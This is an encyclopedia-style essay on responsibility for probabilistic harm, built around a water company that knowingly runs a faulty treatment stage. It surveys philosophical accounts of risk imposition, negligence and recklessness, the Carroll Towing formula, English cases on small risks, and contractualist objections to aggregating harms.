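# Responsibility for Harm That Was Only Probable: Deploying a Process Known to Be Unsafe

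## The question and a worked example

Moral philosophy, criminal law and civil law all address the responsibility of people and organisations that run an activity knowing it will sometimes injure or kill someone. Railways, hospitals, drug makers and road builders all do this to some degree. They do not choose a victim and may never meet one, and often nobody can tell afterwards which injuries the activity caused and which would have happened anyway. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far those who run such activities deserve blame, owe compensation or should face punishment.

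A *known-unsafe process* is an activity, product or system that the people in charge know has some chance of causing harm. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that decides to start it or keep it running.

### A water company and its numbers

A water company supplies a city of one million people. It knows that one stage of its treatment process is faulty but keeps the process running. On any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fault releases something harmful into the supply. Each release kills one resident, and no instrument records the release. The victim dies of an illness that also kills one resident a year from other causes, and doctors cannot tell which deaths the water caused.

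Three assumptions simplify the arithmetic: what happens on one day does not affect the risk on the next, every resident is equally likely to be the victim, and the population stays at a million.

The usual way to put a single figure on such a danger is *expected harm*, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and summed over the possible outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

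Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each h is the harm in it. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) notes that analysts often measure h in deaths, and that calling the product of p and h "the risk" is fairly recent. This usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one.

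On any given day, the water company causes either one death, with probability 0.001, or none, so the expected harm is (0.001 × 1) + (0.999 × 0) = 0.001 deaths. Expected harms add up, so the expected harm over a year is 365 × 0.001 = 0.365 deaths. The probability that the company kills no one is 0.999 for one day and 0.999^365, or about 0.69, for a year. The probability that it kills at least one person in a year is therefore 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%.

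| Period | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death | Risk to each resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 billion |
| One year | 0.365 | 31% | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| Ten years | 3.65 | 97% | about 1 in 274,000 |

The figure of 0.365 deaths a year is an average over possible outcomes. In a given year, the process has about a 69% chance of killing no one, a 25% chance of killing exactly one person, and a 5% chance of killing two or more. The probability that it has killed somebody passes one half on day 693, a little short of two years in.

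A judgment of responsibility has to consider expected harm, but it also has to consider things the table leaves out. Hansson compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person with throwing it down without first checking whether anyone is below. A probability calculation does not obviously express the moral difference between these acts. The same is true in the water case. Suppose a poisoner rolls a thousand-sided die every morning and, whenever it lands on 1, kills a resident chosen by lot. His figures would match the company's in every cell of the table, but hardly anyone would judge him and the company alike.

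### What "1 in 1,000" means

The probability in the example could describe the world or what somebody has reason to believe. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) separates three main concepts: a physical property of things (a radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years), a person's degree of confidence, and the support that evidence gives to a claim.

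On the frequency reading, which belongs with the physical concept, a probability is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, the philosophers Placani and Broadhead give the example of diabetes in men over 60, where the probability is the proportion who have it. For the company, the claim would be that plants with this fault have a release on one day in every thousand. An advantage of this reading is that the frequency is a fact, whatever managers believe. But any one plant belongs to many classes at once. A plant with this fault may also have old pipes or a careful night shift, and plants with each combination may have a different frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Placani and Broadhead report no established solution.

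A deployer's own estimate of the risk is no better as a test. A manager who never opens the inspection reports may sincerely put the chance of a release at one in a billion, but it would be strange if not reading them reduced the risk he is responsible for. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, reviewing John Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* for Jotwell in 2018, describes both difficulties and accepts Oberdiek's solution. The relevant probability is the one a reasonable person would reach on the evidence, including evidence that reasonable inquiry would have turned up. Simons is less sure about Oberdiek's further view that deployers should describe a risk in its gravest form, so that a mine owner considers the danger to miners and not the lower average danger to everyone living in coal country. Simons asks whether the owner must then use the still higher figure for inattentive miners, or for miners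 who are already ill, and he finds no answer in the book.

A case in Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) shows why the evidence matters more than the physical facts in judging wrongdoing. Beth points a revolver at Adam, who has not noticed her, and pulls the trigger, intending to kill him. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a live bullet. In fact she has loaded a blank, so Adam was never going to be shot, but Beth still acts wrongly. Rowe is arguing that a risk is not in itself a harm, but the case also applies to the water company. Suppose that sediment had sealed the faulty stage years ago without anyone noticing. The true frequency of releases would then be zero, yet the company would have made the same decision for the same reasons. Suppose instead that a second fault, which no inspection could have found, had raised the chance of a release to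 1 in 10. It would be harsh to blame the company for the increase.

Judgments of fault therefore treat probability as reasonable belief, given the evidence available at the time of the decision. Frequencies are often the best evidence for that belief. Many moral philosophers use probability this way. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, observes that many theories tie what is permissible on the evidence to the size of the risk, though she thinks they rely too heavily on a number for each individual act. Whether a resident has died, and of what, is still a question of fact, and it matters a great deal when someone seeks compensation. In the worked example, reasonable belief and frequency agree because long records from similar plants show one release per thousand days, and the company has read them.

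### Blame, compensation and punishment

Placani and Broadhead start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1968 distinguished four senses of "responsible". A branch that breaks a window is responsible because it caused the damage. A night manager is responsible for the shelves because that is her job. An adult of sound mind is responsible because he can understand rules and follow them. The fourth sense, liability, is the one at issue with the water company. In law, a person may be liable to punishment or to pay compensation. Hart's moral counterparts are deserving blame and being bound to make amends.

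That leaves three verdicts on the company: it deserves blame, it owes compensation, and it is liable to punishment. Any of them can be true without the others. An employer who carefully chose and trained a driver may still be legally liable for harm the driver causes on the road, although nobody blames the employer. A man who races through a crowded crossing and happens to hit no one deserves blame, but on the ordinary view he owes no compensation. Much blameworthy conduct, such as breaking a promise to a friend, is not a crime.

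Causing harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. In Placani and Broadhead's example, Julia breaks a window because James pushed her. Most accounts of blame also require that the person had control over what they did, knew or should have known what they were doing, and acted wrongly. The water company meets the control and knowledge conditions far more easily than the typical defendant in an accident case, who was distracted or made a mistake. Whether it acted wrongly depends on whether it had a good enough reason to expose people to the danger.

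Blame is harder to assign when the deployer is an organisation. Some philosophers hold that only individuals can deserve blame. If they are right, any blame would have to fall on particular directors or engineers. The *Model Penal Code*, however, counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant. It is the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, and many US states drew on it.

### How civil and criminal law differ

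Compensation is mainly a matter for civil law, particularly tort law, which deals with wrongs such as careless injury. Punishment belongs to criminal law. Arthur Ripstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, describes the contrast in England, the United States and other countries whose law descends from England's. The injured person brings a tort case and normally receives damages if the defendant loses, whereas the state prosecutes a criminal case, and a defendant who loses pays the state a fine or goes to prison.

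The two branches also demand different amounts of proof. A person suing in tort has to show that each part of the claim is more probable than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the US Supreme Court explained that the standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistaken verdict. The two sides share that risk about equally in an ordinary dispute over money, but society takes on almost all of it in a criminal trial because a wrongful conviction does so much damage to the person convicted. Some American courts require stronger evidence in civil cases that allege fraud or near-criminal conduct. In England, the House of Lords held in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child protection case, that the civil standard is "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less",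 however serious the allegation. A bereaved family suing the water company in England would face that same standard, even though it was accusing the company of causing a death.

*Negligence* is the fault of taking less care than a reasonable person would, whether or not one noticed the risk. *Recklessness* is the fault of consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Civil claims for accidental injury typically require negligence. A leading American summary of tort law, quoted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, lists the main considerations as how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome the precautions would have been. The test makes no allowance for personal shortcomings. Ripstein retells the leading case, in which a farmer heard that his hayrick might catch fire by itself and did his honest best to prevent it, but made things worse, burned down his neighbour's cottages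 and had to pay. For some activities, civil law does not require fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who blast with dynamite have a duty not to injure others at all, so careful blasting is no defence.

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, when a statute does not say what state of mind an offence requires, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. A legislature can make negligence sufficient, but the prosecutor must then prove a gross departure from reasonable care, which is more than a civil claimant has to prove. The Code makes exceptions for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to dispense with fault.

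The water company knew about the danger, so it cannot plead ignorance of the risk. If the risk was substantial and running the process was unjustifiable, the company's state of mind looks more like recklessness than carelessness. A homicide charge would still fail unless the prosecutor could show that a release caused a particular death.

### Why the case is hard

The familiar picture of responsibility comes from simpler cases, such as Jack stealing Jill's bicycle. Dale Jamieson, in *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice*, explains that such a case is easy because Jack acts intentionally, he harms another person, anyone can identify both him and the harm, and the two are close together in time and space. The water company fits this picture badly. It keeps the process running on purpose, but it does not want anybody to die and has no particular victim in mind. After a death, nobody can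 tell whether a release or the ordinary illness caused it, let alone on which day the release happened. In any single year, there is most likely no victim.

Each resident seems to have little to complain about individually, since a yearly risk of 1 in 2.7 million of being killed by the process is far smaller than the risk of travelling by road. Yet the process will almost certainly kill at least one of the residents within ten years.

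The company can also reasonably reply that whole societies knowingly accept deaths, a point Ripstein reports as common among economists who study law. Societies permit cars and lorries, and they build large projects on which some workers will die. A speed limit of 5 miles an hour would prevent most road deaths, but the other losses would be too great, from spoiled food to slow ambulances. If knowing that somebody will probably die were enough for blame, every roads minister would be to blame too. This only partly helps the company, because the argument for fast roads rests on what people get in return for the danger, and so far nobody has said what the residents get from a faulty treatment stage.

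This case raises several questions. Does the company wrong residents whom it endangers but never hurts? How much danger can cheaper water, or any other benefit, justify? Does knowing that someone will probably die, without knowing who, count as knowingly killing? Has the company caused a death if it only made one more likely, or if it was one polluter among many? Does it matter if the harm comes through other people's choices or a machine? How could a family prove its case, and should the company pay even if it was right to take the risk? May the state step in before anyone is hurt? Does a lucky decade without deaths make the company less blameworthy? What can anyone hold the company responsible for?

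## Why exposing people to risk needs a justification even if nobody is hurt

A man finds a woman asleep. He puts one bullet in a six-shooter, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. She sleeps on and never finds out, and he never does it again. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed them in the 1980s. They call the danger to the sleeper a *pure risk*, one that never turns into injury or distress.

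Almost everyone agrees that the man acted wrongly, but it is much harder to say what he did to her. She has no injury and no bad memory, and her life goes on exactly as it would have if he had stayed at home. In most years the water company's customers are in the same position, because the company endangers all of them and kills none. If nothing happened to them, it is not obvious that the company has anything to justify.

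Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the roulette case has the usual signs of an infringed right. No amount of fun could justify pulling the trigger. A bystander could use force, perhaps even extreme force, to stop the man. The state could punish him even though the sleeper is unharmed.

### A right against risk

The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others, but such a right seems to forbid too much. Making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If every risk infringes a right, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then almost every action is forbidden. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

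One repair is to limit the right to high risks, say those above 1 in 500,000. Ordinary Russian roulette, at 1 in 6, is far above that threshold, and making toast is far below it.

But suppose the man picks his gun at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. With six chambers to a gun, the sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. That is below the limit, so he infringes no right of hers. Yet nobody who saw him take aim would let him carry on after learning the odds. His fun still doesn't justify the risk, and using force to stop him still seems appropriate. However low the limit is, adding more empty revolvers would bring the risk below it. Many contractualists, who judge an act by the complaints that individuals could make against it, face the same difficulty because they discount each complaint by the probability of harm.

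A second problem comes from a case of David McCarthy's. A landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He can secretly tip it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking in a harmful dose. Or he can tip it into a river with a million people living downstream, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If those risks are independent, the probability that the river discharge harms at least one person is

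1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

The river discharge harms one person on average, and the pond discharge harms 0.001. But with the limit at 1 in 500,000, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right, while using the river infringes no one's. This implies that, other things being equal, the landowner should choose the river, which cannot be right because its expected harm is a thousand times greater.

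On a single day, the water company creates the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a victim as the pond discharge, but each resident's share is only 1 in 1 billion, roughly the risk from toast. After a thousand days the figures match the river: each resident has faced a risk of about one in a million, and the chance of at least one death is 63%. A right against high risks would let the company continue for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, before anyone's total risk reached the limit of 1 in 500,000. If each day's decision counts separately, the company never reaches that limit, so the residents' rights would depend on how often the board met, which would be odd.

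According to Smith, McCarthy answers by returning to a right against every risk, however small, but denying that rights are absolute. If someone suddenly falls ill and only a drug from another person's stockpile will save his life, he may take it without asking, even though he infringes the owner's right. Similarly, a man who makes toast infringes his neighbours' rights, but he acts permissibly if his reasons sufficiently outweigh the burden on them. On this view, using the pond involves one infringement and using the river involves a million, so the river comes out worse, as it should.

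Critics reply that this makes rights too weak. People usually make toast because they prefer it to bread. If such a slight preference can override a right, the right gives little protection, and it is hard to see why the roulette player's fun should not count at all.

Following a suggestion of Thomson's, McCarthy says that the roulette player intends to put the sleeper in danger, whereas the man with the toaster merely foresees a danger. Smith tests this with two cases. In the first, a man's toaster has broken, and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he will play roulette on the sleeper with one of the 100,000 revolvers. He only wants toast, but if he agrees he is hardly better than a man who does it for the thrill. In the second, a man who does not want toast switches on his toaster purely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of fire. That is a nasty thing to want, but the neighbour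 would not be justified in breaking his fingers to stop him.

Robert Nozick suggested earlier that mining, driving and running trains differ from roulette because they have social value and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts this too, because making toast would be no more objectionable if few people owned toasters, and playing roulette on strangers would not become acceptable if it became customary.

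The argument about intentions matters for the water company, which does not want anyone to be in danger. If Smith is right, being willing to endanger people for a trivial gain is nearly as bad as wanting to endanger them. The company therefore has to show that the gain was not trivial, because saying it meant no harm is a weak defense.

### Measuring risk by what would need explaining

Smith proposes keeping a limit but changing what it measures. He thinks the word "risk" covers both the probability of the harm and how abnormal the harm would be, which depends on how much extra explanation it would need.

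If the man with 100,000 revolvers kills the sleeper, the death needs no special explanation. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and the one that came up was as normal a place for it as any other. Similarly, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but none is more surprising than the rest. But if a neighbour dies because someone made toast, people will look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring, or a gas leak when nobody was awake to raise the alarm.

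To make the idea exact, Smith ranks the possible ways events could go, which philosophers call possible worlds, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal rank 1, and so on. Then:

abnormality of a harm = (lowest rank at which the act leads to the harm) − (lowest rank at which the act happens at all)

Smith proposes a right that others not act in ways that make a person's being harmed less abnormal than some threshold. Russian roulette infringes this right because being harmed would not be abnormal at all, however many revolvers there are, whereas harm from making toast would be abnormal enough to stay within the threshold. Smith also keeps probability as a legitimate measure of risk, which explains why roulette with more revolvers can still be less bad.

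The proposal also covers risks spread over a crowd. A 63% chance that somebody is harmed can consist of a million people's tiny individual chances, but abnormality can't be divided among people in this way. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to fall ill, then some particular person falls ill in a normal course of events, and illness is a normal outcome for that person. When all million people downstream are in the same situation, illness is a normal outcome for each of them, so the landowner infringes a million rights.

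The answer changes if a high fence and the threat of prosecution keep people away from the river. A victim would then have had to climb the fence, which needs explaining. The discharge might infringe nobody's right, even if the overall chance of a victim were still 63%. Smith accepts this result and suggests that anyone who insists the river is always worse should stop trying to derive that from individual rights alone. Comparing expected harms would always rank the river as worse than the pond, but it could also rank roulette, with enough revolvers, as better than toast.

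Whether a death from the tap needs further explanation depends on how one describes what the water company is doing. The death is abnormal if the company is "supplying treated water", and a faulty treatment stage would explain it, but it needs no further explanation if the company is "running a stage that releases something harmful one day in a thousand". Smith acknowledges that a complete theory would need a principled way of choosing the description, but he does not offer one.

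The second description seems right here. Smith tentatively suggests that abnormality matters because an abnormal harm results partly from factors outside the agent's awareness and control, so the agent is not fully responsible for it. But the company knew about the fault and could have shut the stage down. On this reading, the company infringes a million rights every day, even though each resident's odds are no worse than those from a neighbour's toaster.

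Smith's right handles the cases better than either of the other two rights, but it may rule out too much. Exhaust from a single car reaches many people in varying amounts. If the largest doses sometimes do damage in the ordinary course of things, every driver infringes the rights of everyone downwind, and the right would again come close to ruling out ordinary activity. Smith's right also doesn't distinguish the company from the poisoner with the thousand-sided die, because a death would be perfectly normal in both cases. The poisoner must be worse for some other reason, presumably because of his reasons for acting.

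### Is a risk itself a harm?

Some philosophers think the risk itself was a harm to the sleeper, separate from the injury it might have caused.

Things would be simpler if risks were themselves harms. Bowen (2022) rejects this view in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* but explains its appeal. John Stuart Mill thought the state may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and a ban on playing Russian roulette on sleeping people easily meets that condition if the game harms them. Most theories of self-defence require the force to be proportionate to the harm it averts, and if the chamber is empty, there seems to be no harm to avert unless the risk itself counts as one. Rowe adds that the view also matters for compensation, which many people think wrongdoers owe only to those they have harmed. If risks are harms, the water company might owe something to a million people every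 day. Courts have also had to decide whether risks are harms.

Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that imposing an unwanted risk on people harms them, whatever happens next, because they have a legitimate interest in avoiding it. Her argument relies on the claims that people prefer, other things being equal, not to face a chance of harm, and that thwarting a preference is bad for the person who has it.

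Bowen objects that people normally want safety for the sake of something else. A man who hopes for snow only because he wants to ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he does not ski. Likewise, the sleeper would want to avoid the risk because she does not want a bullet in her head, and she did not get one. Bowen also imagines a woman who would not mind an injury because she would be fully compensated for it. It would be strange if she still objected to a chance of that injury. He allows that a few people may want safety for its own sake and that a risk might harm them. But then Russian roulette would harm only some sleepers, though it is wrong to play it on any of them.

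The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who holds that a risk may be a wrong but can never be a harm, raises a different objection, which is that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. Bowen finds this less convincing, because someone who ties harm to desire can accept that a risk does not harm a person who does not mind it. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire view against the main objections while conceding that it is widely unpopular.

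Rowe asks when a risk is supposed to harm the person exposed to it. Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that points at Adam, who knows nothing about it. The gun fires if ball 13 comes out. There is no risk before Beth switches the machine on or after a ball has come out, so the risk could only harm Adam while the balls are tumbling. Suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows every relevant cause, predicts that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would not pay a penny to stop the machine. If the risk itself were harming Adam, the guardian ought to pay something.

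The example assumes that a draw can be a matter of chance even when earlier causes fix the result. Rowe makes this assumption openly and says that his opponents share it. Someone who thinks real chance requires an open future can reject the predictor, and with it this part of the argument. *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (Stefánsson 2024) replies to Rowe that a pure risk can be a harm, given the right understanding of objective probability. Stefánsson's example of a pure risk is a woman whose heart condition could kill her under enough stress, but who never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. Many people would say she was worse off than someone with a healthy heart. It is less clear that they would still say so after looking back over her long and untroubled life.

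#### Lost options

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that exposing people to risk needs a justification because people have an interest in autonomy. They run their own lives by choosing among acceptable options, and a risk can take some of those options away. For example, a trap on a path means that walking that way is no longer a safe option, even if nobody steps in the trap or knows about it. He accepts that some risks do not matter in this way, such as the risk from a trap in a remote forest to someone who spends every day in a city.

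The account is hard to apply to the sleeper, who was not choosing anything. Bowen finds no obvious valuable option that the gunman took from her. He adds that newborn babies and people with advanced dementia have little or no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette on them is clearly wrong. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, uses the example of someone shooting at a patient in a coma. She also doubts that the account gives the right reason even when the victim is awake. If a bullet flies past a man's head, one step to the left would have killed him, but he would resent the attempt to kill him rather than the loss of the option to step left.

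Rowe objects to the comparison with traps. A trap changes the path whether or not anyone has thought about it, but risk in Oberdiek's sense depends on reasonable belief, and a belief cannot block a path. In Rowe's case of the blank, Adam was perfectly safe where he was. Sebok, reviewing Oberdiek's argument for Jotwell in 2013, similarly complained that a risk "limits" someone's options only metaphorically.

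The account fits the water company better than the case that started the debate, because the residents are awake and choosing what to drink, and the company has removed their option of tap water without an avoidable danger in it. A danger of one in a billion a day may not spoil that option, though, since most people would go on drinking the water if the alternative were at all inconvenient.

#### Intended risks

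Placani makes a narrower claim, about people who raise the chance of a harm because they want it to happen. Such a person treats someone else as a target and sets back that person's interest in dignity, meaning the respect due to an equal. A would-be killer does this as soon as he acts, even if he misses. Heidi Hurd had argued that calling a risk a wrong is circular, since a risk is always a risk of some wrong. Placani answers that the insult of being made a target is a separate harm from the injury that may or may not follow.

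Rowe replies that the insult has nothing to do with probability. Beth insults Adam by pointing what she believes is a loaded gun at him, whether or not he is in real danger. If so, Placani has shown only that attempts can harm people, not that risks can.

Placani's account applies to the poisoner, but it is unclear whether it applies to the company. She distinguishes wanting harm from wanting only danger, as a man might who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make it more exciting. The company wants neither. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but she does not specify which ones do.

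Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, concludes more modestly that neither thwarted preferences nor reduced autonomy shows that a risk is a harm in itself. A risk can still have harmful effects, such as psychological distress, and may be wrong for that reason, but only in a narrow range of cases. If the city learned about the faulty stage, thousands of people might lie awake worrying, and the company would have harmed them even in a year without a release. The company could avoid this harm by keeping the fault secret, but secrecy would hardly improve its conduct, so distress cannot be the main reason that conduct is wrong.

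### Starting from the wrong of killing

Most people would give a much simpler answer, that playing roulette on a sleeper is wrong because it might kill her. The harm and autonomy accounts instead explain the wrong by something bad that happened to her even though she was not shot. *What's Wrong with Risk?* (Parr and Slavny 2019) argues that this is a mistake. One of its objections is that both accounts fail if the world is deterministic. In such a world the chamber was always going to be empty, so nothing real threatened the sleeper, but the man still acted wrongly. According to the paper's alternative, the Buck-Passing Account, risking her death is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make killing her wrong.

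On this account, risking someone's death is worse than risking a bruise because killing is worse than bruising. Babies and patients in a coma need no separate treatment, since killing them is also wrong. The river is worse than the pond because the landowner is more likely to harm someone.

Thomson noticed an obstacle to any explanation of this kind. The man did not harm the sleeper, so he cannot have infringed her right by harming her. A defender can reply that killing is wrong in general, whether or not any particular killing occurs, and that this is enough to count against risking one. Intentions cause a further difficulty. If a murder is wrong partly because of the murderer's aim, then a roulette player who wants the sleeper dead already has that aim in full, and pulling the trigger does not make it more probable. So probability cannot be the only link between killing and risking.

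The 100,000 revolvers are a problem for this account too. If risking death is wrong in proportion to the probability of death, a round with enough revolvers is no worse than making toast. The account therefore needs another factor, such as intention or Smith's idea of abnormality.

### What each account explains

| Source of the wrong | Roulette with one revolver | Roulette with 100,000 | Toast | The water company |
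|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right against every risk | Explained | Wrong, but hard to separate from toast | Infringes rights, though permissible | Infringes a million rights |
| Right against high probability | Explained | Not explained | No objection | No objection for the first 2,000 days |
| Smith's right against normal harms | Explained | Explained | No objection | Infringes a million rights, if the fault is part of the description |
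| Thwarted wish for safety | Only if the sleeper wants safety for its own sake | The same | Also a harm to anyone with that wish | A harm only to residents with that wish |
| Lost options | Not explained | Not explained | Probably no objection | Fits residents who can choose, but the loss is slight |
| Insult to dignity | Explained if the man wants to hurt her | The same | No objection, unless meant to harm | Left open |
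| Wrong of killing | Explained | Wrong, but hard to separate from toast | Very slightly wrong | Wrong in proportion to the risk |

No account in the table gets every case right. Those that treat risk as a harm do worst with the sleeper, which is a problem because she is the plainest example of someone wronged without injury. They may still be right about particular people, such as a resident who knows about the fault and dreads every glass of water. But the company owes its customers a justification whether or not they have suffered a hidden injury. It is enough that the company might kill them, knows this, and has chosen to tolerate the fault that creates the danger.

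The most promising explanation therefore seems to be the simple one, which bases the wrong of imposing risk on the wrong of killing, with some allowance for how normal a death would be. Rowe took up the question again in *What Is Wrong with Imposing Risk of Harm?* (2025), and philosophers have not settled it. On either part of that explanation, the company needs a reason to run the faulty stage even on days when nothing escapes, because it cannot know beforehand which days those will be.

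## How much risk may be imposed for a benefit

The water company could repair its faulty stage. If the repair cost $1 million a year, or $1 on each resident's bill, refusing to pay for it would look indefensible. If it cost $1 billion, or $1,000 each, many residents would object to paying. The repair may stop being worth its price somewhere between those amounts, if it makes sense to weigh a life against a water bill at all. American tort law has a well-known formula for finding that point.

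### The Carroll Towing formula

The formula comes from a dispute over a sunken barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 a tug was rearranging barges in New York's crowded harbour when six broke loose, because two men from the tug had not properly secured the *Anna C*'s ropes. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the day before, and nobody noticed the leak.

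In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals decision, the judges had to decide whether the barge's owners had been careless too and should bear part of their own loss. Judge Learned Hand went through a century of cases about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He suggested that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault when

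B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a busy harbour, and that a bargee should not be confined to his barge. The court decided only that the owners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. This bargee's excuse was invented, and the owners bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

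The water company does have figures. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, running the faulty stage for a year carries an expected loss of 0.365 × $10 million = $3.65 million. If a repair would end the releases for $1 million a year, B is smaller than P × L, and the company is negligent if it does nothing. If the only effective repair costs $5 million a year, B is larger and the company may leave the fault alone, although this will kill someone about every three years on average.

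The answer is the same whatever period the company considers. For a single day, the expected loss is $10,000, and the share of the repair cost is about $2,700 for the cheaper repair and $13,700 for the $5 million one, so the company has to make only the cheaper repair. This is an improvement on the right against high risks, under which the answer depended on how often the board met. But the answer does depend on the dollar value assigned to a life, and if a death counts for more than $13.7 million, the company has to make the $5 million repair as well. Judges who use the formula seem to expect companies to make this kind of calculation, although American juries have sometimes punished companies for putting it in writing.

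### Small risks in the English courts

English judges reached a similar test more slowly. *Bolton v Stone*, which the House of Lords decided in 1951, concerned a cricket ball that hit Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. The batsman had hit it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter thought the evidence showed that six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years. Stone sued the club and lost. The club knew that a ball might get out, but in Lord Porter's view it was liable only if injury was probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. Otherwise, he reasoned, nobody could drive a car or fly a plane without risking liability.

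Lord Reid, who sat in the same case, thought the difficulty of preventing the danger should not count. In his view, a small risk needed no excuse, but if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all.

Lord Reid changed his mind about small risks, and about the relevance of cost, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (*The Wagon Mound No. 2*). The Privy Council decided the case in 1966, and it was reported in 1967. A ship had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour through an open valve. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire damaged two other ships. The trial judge, whose findings appear in H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, found that the ship's officers would have considered a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, so he dismissed the negligence claim.

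The Privy Council disagreed. Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. No such reason existed here, since a vigilant ship's engineer would have noticed the leak early and could have stopped it at no cost. Dias (1967) noted in *Trouble on Oiled Waters* that this statement superseded Lord Reid's earlier remark about ignoring the difficulty of precautions.

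English judges therefore weigh much the same factors as Hand did, but they demand more of a person who knows about the danger, who must give a reason for leaving it alone. An expense of $5 million might be reason enough for the water company, but a dollar per customer would not be. Under Lord Reid's 1951 approach, the company would have had to stop in either case, because a 31% chance of killing someone each year is not a small risk.

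### A million small savings and one death

If the company leaves the more expensive fault alone, each resident saves $5 a year and every few years one of them dies. This option scores better under the formula because the formula adds up a million small savings. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon invented a case against this kind of addition, which *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, has had an accident and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching.

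Suppose that a viewer's annoyance counts for $1 and Jones's agony for $1 million. With two million viewers, the total annoyance counts for $2 million, so by this reckoning Jones should be left there. Raising the figure for his agony only raises the number of viewers needed to justify leaving him. Almost nobody accepts this conclusion, because no viewer stands to lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering, and the slight annoyance of two million people does not add up to one person's agony.

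The company can reply that each resident gets both the saving and the risk, whereas Jones gets the shocks while other people watch the football. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 in 2.7 million chance of death is worth $3.65, so a resident thinking only of herself would keep her $5. The company is making the choice she would make anyway. This is a good reply if the savings reach the residents. If the shareholders keep the money, the residents' position is much closer to Jones's.

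The tort scholar Gregory Keating rejects the balancing test for risks of death and devastating injury. He thinks people who create significant risks of this kind should reduce them as far as is feasible, meaning until further precautions would threaten the activity itself. Someone who dies or suffers a devastating injury loses the conditions for leading a life of their own, and going without extra comfort or income is not a loss of the same kind. A water company with a million customers can charge each of them another $5 without going out of business, so Keating's standard requires it to make the $5 million repair.

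Critics reply that money spent on one danger is not available for others. The $5 million repair prevents 0.365 deaths a year, or about $13.7 million per death prevented. If a hospital could prevent a death for $2 million, the same money would save two or three people a year. Strict precautions can also push people towards something more dangerous, for instance if safer trains mean higher fares and some passengers drive instead.

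These are serious objections to a government applying Keating's standard everywhere. They are weaker as a defense of the water company, which is not proposing to give the $5 million to a hospital. It would also be odd for someone endangering others to reply that protecting them is expensive and that saving strangers would cost less.

### Complaints before and after the harm

Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, explains why Jones should be rescued without adding up the viewers' interests. An act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them individually, so the viewers' complaints cannot be added together. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Jones's complaint is far stronger than any one viewer's, so no viewer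 could reasonably reject a principle that requires rescuing him.

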